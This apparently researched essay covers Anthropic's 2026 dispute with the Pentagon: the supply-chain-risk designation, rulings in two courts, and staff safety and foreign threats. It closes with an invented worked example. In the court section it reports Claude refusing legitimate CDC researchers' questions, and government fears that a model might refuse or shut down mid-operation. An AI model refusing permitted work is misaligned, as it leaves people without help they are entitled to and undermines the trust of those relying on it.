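Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential. He refused on 26 February.

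Trump announced the government-wide ban the next afternoon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Michael was still negotiating on the morning the letter arrived. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

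Anthropic told the court that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, so most of the money at stake came from other customers, many of whom were worried about their own government business. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions.

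Amodei did not cite foreign threats as a reason for the limits. His statement appeared two days before the war and almost five weeks before the IRGC's list. In September 2025, also before the war, Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit that later helped track Iran's leaders. So neither case shows a company giving up military work because Iran had threatened it in 2026. A company that did withdraw out of fear might not say so, and the timing of its withdrawal alone would not prove that motive.

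### OpenAI's agreement and the employees' brief

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its place there. The deal included some safeguards, but people disagreed about how effective they were. In a leaked memo, Amodei called them "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Platformer reported in early March that OpenAI was renegotiating to add safeguards because the first ones had not reassured the public. OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, but because it also sought safeguards, it is not a clear example of full acceptance.

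OpenAI then came under pressure from the public. About three dozen people protested outside its headquarters, with chants including "Quit your job!", and several told Platformer they had recently stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies." But the company objected to the government's designation of its rival.

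Some OpenAI employees went further and supported Anthropic in court. They and some Google employees, all acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs in the Washington appeals court on 13 March and 22 April, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians also filed briefs for Anthropic. Only one outside brief on the docket supported the Pentagon.

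In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued in a brief that the government's actions would "chill" debate among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. The brief is good evidence that some staff want labs to be free to set limits. The passages the judge quoted are about free discussion, not employees' safety from foreign attack, so the brief offers little evidence of whether those staff would accept the danger that state work may bring.

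### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
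| Effect | Struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, which Michael completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no technical means to change a model or shut it down once the military has it. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

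The Washington court was more worried about what Anthropic might build into a model beforehand. Its majority wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas, sided with Hegseth, who had argued that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The opinion called this a "deeply sobering prospect". Both courts could be right about the technology, since a lab may have no off switch and still have trained its model to refuse certain requests.

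They also gave different weight to similar evidence. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was probably the incident Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A commercial model's refusal to answer a question about disease is weak evidence of how a specially trained military model would behave, but it does show that built-in refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work.

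It matters to other labs whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism. Lin thought the criticism was decisive, but the D.C. Circuit, in an 8 April order that left the designation in force, described the refusal itself as the impetus. A lab that refuses quietly might lose only the contract if Lin is right, but keeping quiet would not help much if the D.C. Circuit is right.

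On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision on the request was known in early December.

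For now, the Pentagon can exclude a lab over limits that the lab adopted in good faith. The California ruling makes it harder for the government to extend such a ban to the lab's other business. The dispute did not end all of Anthropic's government work. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, by April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the company's new model, Mythos.

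### Does military work make a company a target?

Iran and Russia both cited companies' military work as their reason for targeting them. Platformer reported that in March Iranian state media justified the strike on Amazon's data centre in Bahrain by citing the company's support for "US military and intelligence activities". Iran gave a similar reason when it struck there again in July. Russia's April list named makers of drones and parts for Ukraine. The man accused of stalking Palantir's employees told the FBI that his contacts had mentioned the company's supplies to Ukraine.

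The IRGC's list supports the argument less well, since it left out known military suppliers such as Amazon and Anthropic but included Apple and Tesla.

Companies like Apple and Tesla, which opponents of withdrawing from government work often cite, are better evidence about which companies get named as targets than about which get attacked. All the known serious damage to technology companies in the Gulf was to the operations of Amazon, a military supplier. But Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, and none of them is known to have suffered comparable damage there. Working for governments probably raises the risk of attack, but a company's location and the size of its buildings may matter just as much.

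A company can also make foreign enemies without a military contract, as Facebook and Twitter did by removing Islamic State accounts. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Declining Pentagon work would not make the Chinese government object less to that decision.

### Employees who did not choose the work

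The people endangered by government work often had no part in the decision to take it on. A salesperson in Virginia may negotiate a military contract, while a technician in Bahrain who had no say in it works in the building that Iran attacks. The technician is a civilian under the law of war but could still be killed by a drone. An agent who waits outside an office, as the man accused of stalking Palantir's staff allegedly did, can't easily tell who works on military projects and may not care.

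A lab can get meaningful consent from some of its staff by telling applicants that it does military work, staffing a separate unit with volunteers, and letting people leave a threatened country without losing their jobs. Existing employees need the same choices before the lab signs a contract, because they may have joined when it had no military customers.

This still leaves many people out. A foreign worker whose visa depends on the job can't freely refuse, and cleaners and guards often work for another firm. A lab also may not be allowed to tell most of its staff what a classified contract involves, but it can usually say that such work exists and explain how it would protect people if the company became a target.

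The best argument for caution is that if military work adds even a little danger, the company should not impose that danger on people who get nothing in return and can't leave. This holds even if military work is not the main cause of attacks. But the argument supports moving and protecting those people at least as strongly as it supports turning down the contract.

### Does retreat reward coercion?

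A state that gets one company to drop a contract by threatening it has reason to threaten the next. Google's removal of the voting app in Russia is the clearest support for this view, because bailiffs seized the company's money there about six months later. Removing the app may have kept one executive out of prison, which was a good reason to do it, but it did not give the company lasting protection.

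The argument applies to companies that retreat under threat. A lab that declines military work before anyone threatens it does not reward an attacker. The argument also applies when the threat comes from a company's own government. If Anthropic had given up its limits under Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon would have had more reason to set deadlines for other suppliers.

A company that resists threats bears most of the danger, while other companies share the benefit. It would be unreasonable to expect a drone maker to risk the lives of its 70 employees to deter Russia from threatening bigger firms. A government that wants its suppliers to keep working for it despite threats should help pay for their guards, relocation and insurance.

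Another reason to keep working for governments, largely separate from coercion, is to help defend democracies. Amodei wrote that he believed deeply in using AI for this purpose. A company that agrees may decide the work is worth some danger, as arms makers have long done, provided it is honest with the people who share the risk.

### Clearances, warnings and protection

Government work can give a company access to information it would not otherwise get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, when the two disputed limits were already in force. A facility clearance allows a company to support classified projects. If officials learned of a plot against the company, they could also tell its cleared staff details they might have to withhold from others.

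A clearance does not entitle a company to every relevant warning, because officials still decide who needs to know. The benefit of a clearance is also hard to measure, since a secret warning that works may never become public. Companies that do no government work can still get official security advice, and the American intelligence agencies' duty to warn does not depend on a contract.

There is less evidence that working for a government protects a company from physical attack. Amazon's Pentagon contract did not prevent repeated Iranian attacks on its data centres. Air defences in the Gulf protect whole cities, including companies that do no military work.

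Clearances may help more against spies, because the government can vet people more thoroughly than an employer can. But many of the researchers who know a lab's methods may have no clearance, so they would not have gone through this vetting.

A lab could lose any of these benefits if the government turns against it. Anthropic's clearance and two years of praise from government customers did not prevent its designation. A lab should therefore value a clearance for the work and information it brings, but not count on it for protection in a dispute.

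### A worked decision

Suppose a lab called Larch has 3,000 employees, 40 of them in Dubai. In the same month, its own government offers it a classified contract and a developer in Abu Dhabi offers to rent it a data centre. Larch has to weigh the offers separately because it could accept either one without the other. All the figures in this example are invented.

Larch first decides that it would not help with mass surveillance of its own country's citizens at any price, so it cannot accept the contract in full. With this one limit, the contract would earn $40 million a year. A separate unit with its own staff and servers in its home country would cost $10 million of that, and extra protection for employees another $3 million, leaving $27 million.

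Larch also has to allow for a fight with its government over the limit. If a fight would cost $200 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, the average cost is $10 million a year, which reduces the contract's annual value from $27 million to $17 million. The contract breaks even at a 13.5 percent chance of a fight (27 ÷ 200), and Larch should decline it if the chance is higher. An American lab dealing with the Pentagon should probably assume a chance well above 5 percent, because Hegseth's January order requires "any lawful use" in every AI contract.

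Renting a data centre in Abu Dhabi would save Larch $30 million a year compared with its next best site. A serious attack would cost Larch $400 million in lost computing power and delays, even though the developer owns the building. The site is worth renting if the yearly chance of such an attack is below 7.5 percent (30 ÷ 400). Larch estimates this chance at 3 percent without the contract, so the average loss is $12 million a year and the net gain is $18 million a year.

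Larch then checks whether one decision changes the other. If the contract raised the risk to the data centre from 3 to 5 percent, the data centre would still gain $10 million a year, and taking both it and the contract would be worth $27 million. If the contract raised the risk to 9 percent, the data centre would lose $6 million a year on average. Larch should then take only one, and the two are worth almost the same. Amazon's experience suggests that military work raises the risk, but one company's experience isn't enough to estimate by how much.

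Averages also don't show how bad the worst year could be. A loss of $400 million might bankrupt Larch. A site one-fifth the size would put only $80 million at risk, and the break-even chance of attack would still be 7.5 percent. At a 5 percent chance of attack, Larch would gain an average of only $2 million a year from the smaller site instead of $10 million, but it could survive losing the site.

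These sums don't include the value of people's lives. Before signing the contract, Larch offers all 40 employees in Dubai a transfer. At $100,000 each, moving everyone would be a one-time cost of $4 million, which the contract could easily cover. Larch also makes sure that nobody has to work at the data centre during an attack, and refuses to run any military work there.

Larch decides to accept the contract with its one limit and rent the smaller site. It also writes down in advance what would change its mind. If Iran strikes any data centre in the UAE, Larch will move its services out and send its people home the same day. If its own government insists on removing the limit, Larch will help the government switch to another supplier. If a foreign state demands that Larch drop the contract, Larch will reassess the danger to its staff, but it will not leave because of the demand alone.
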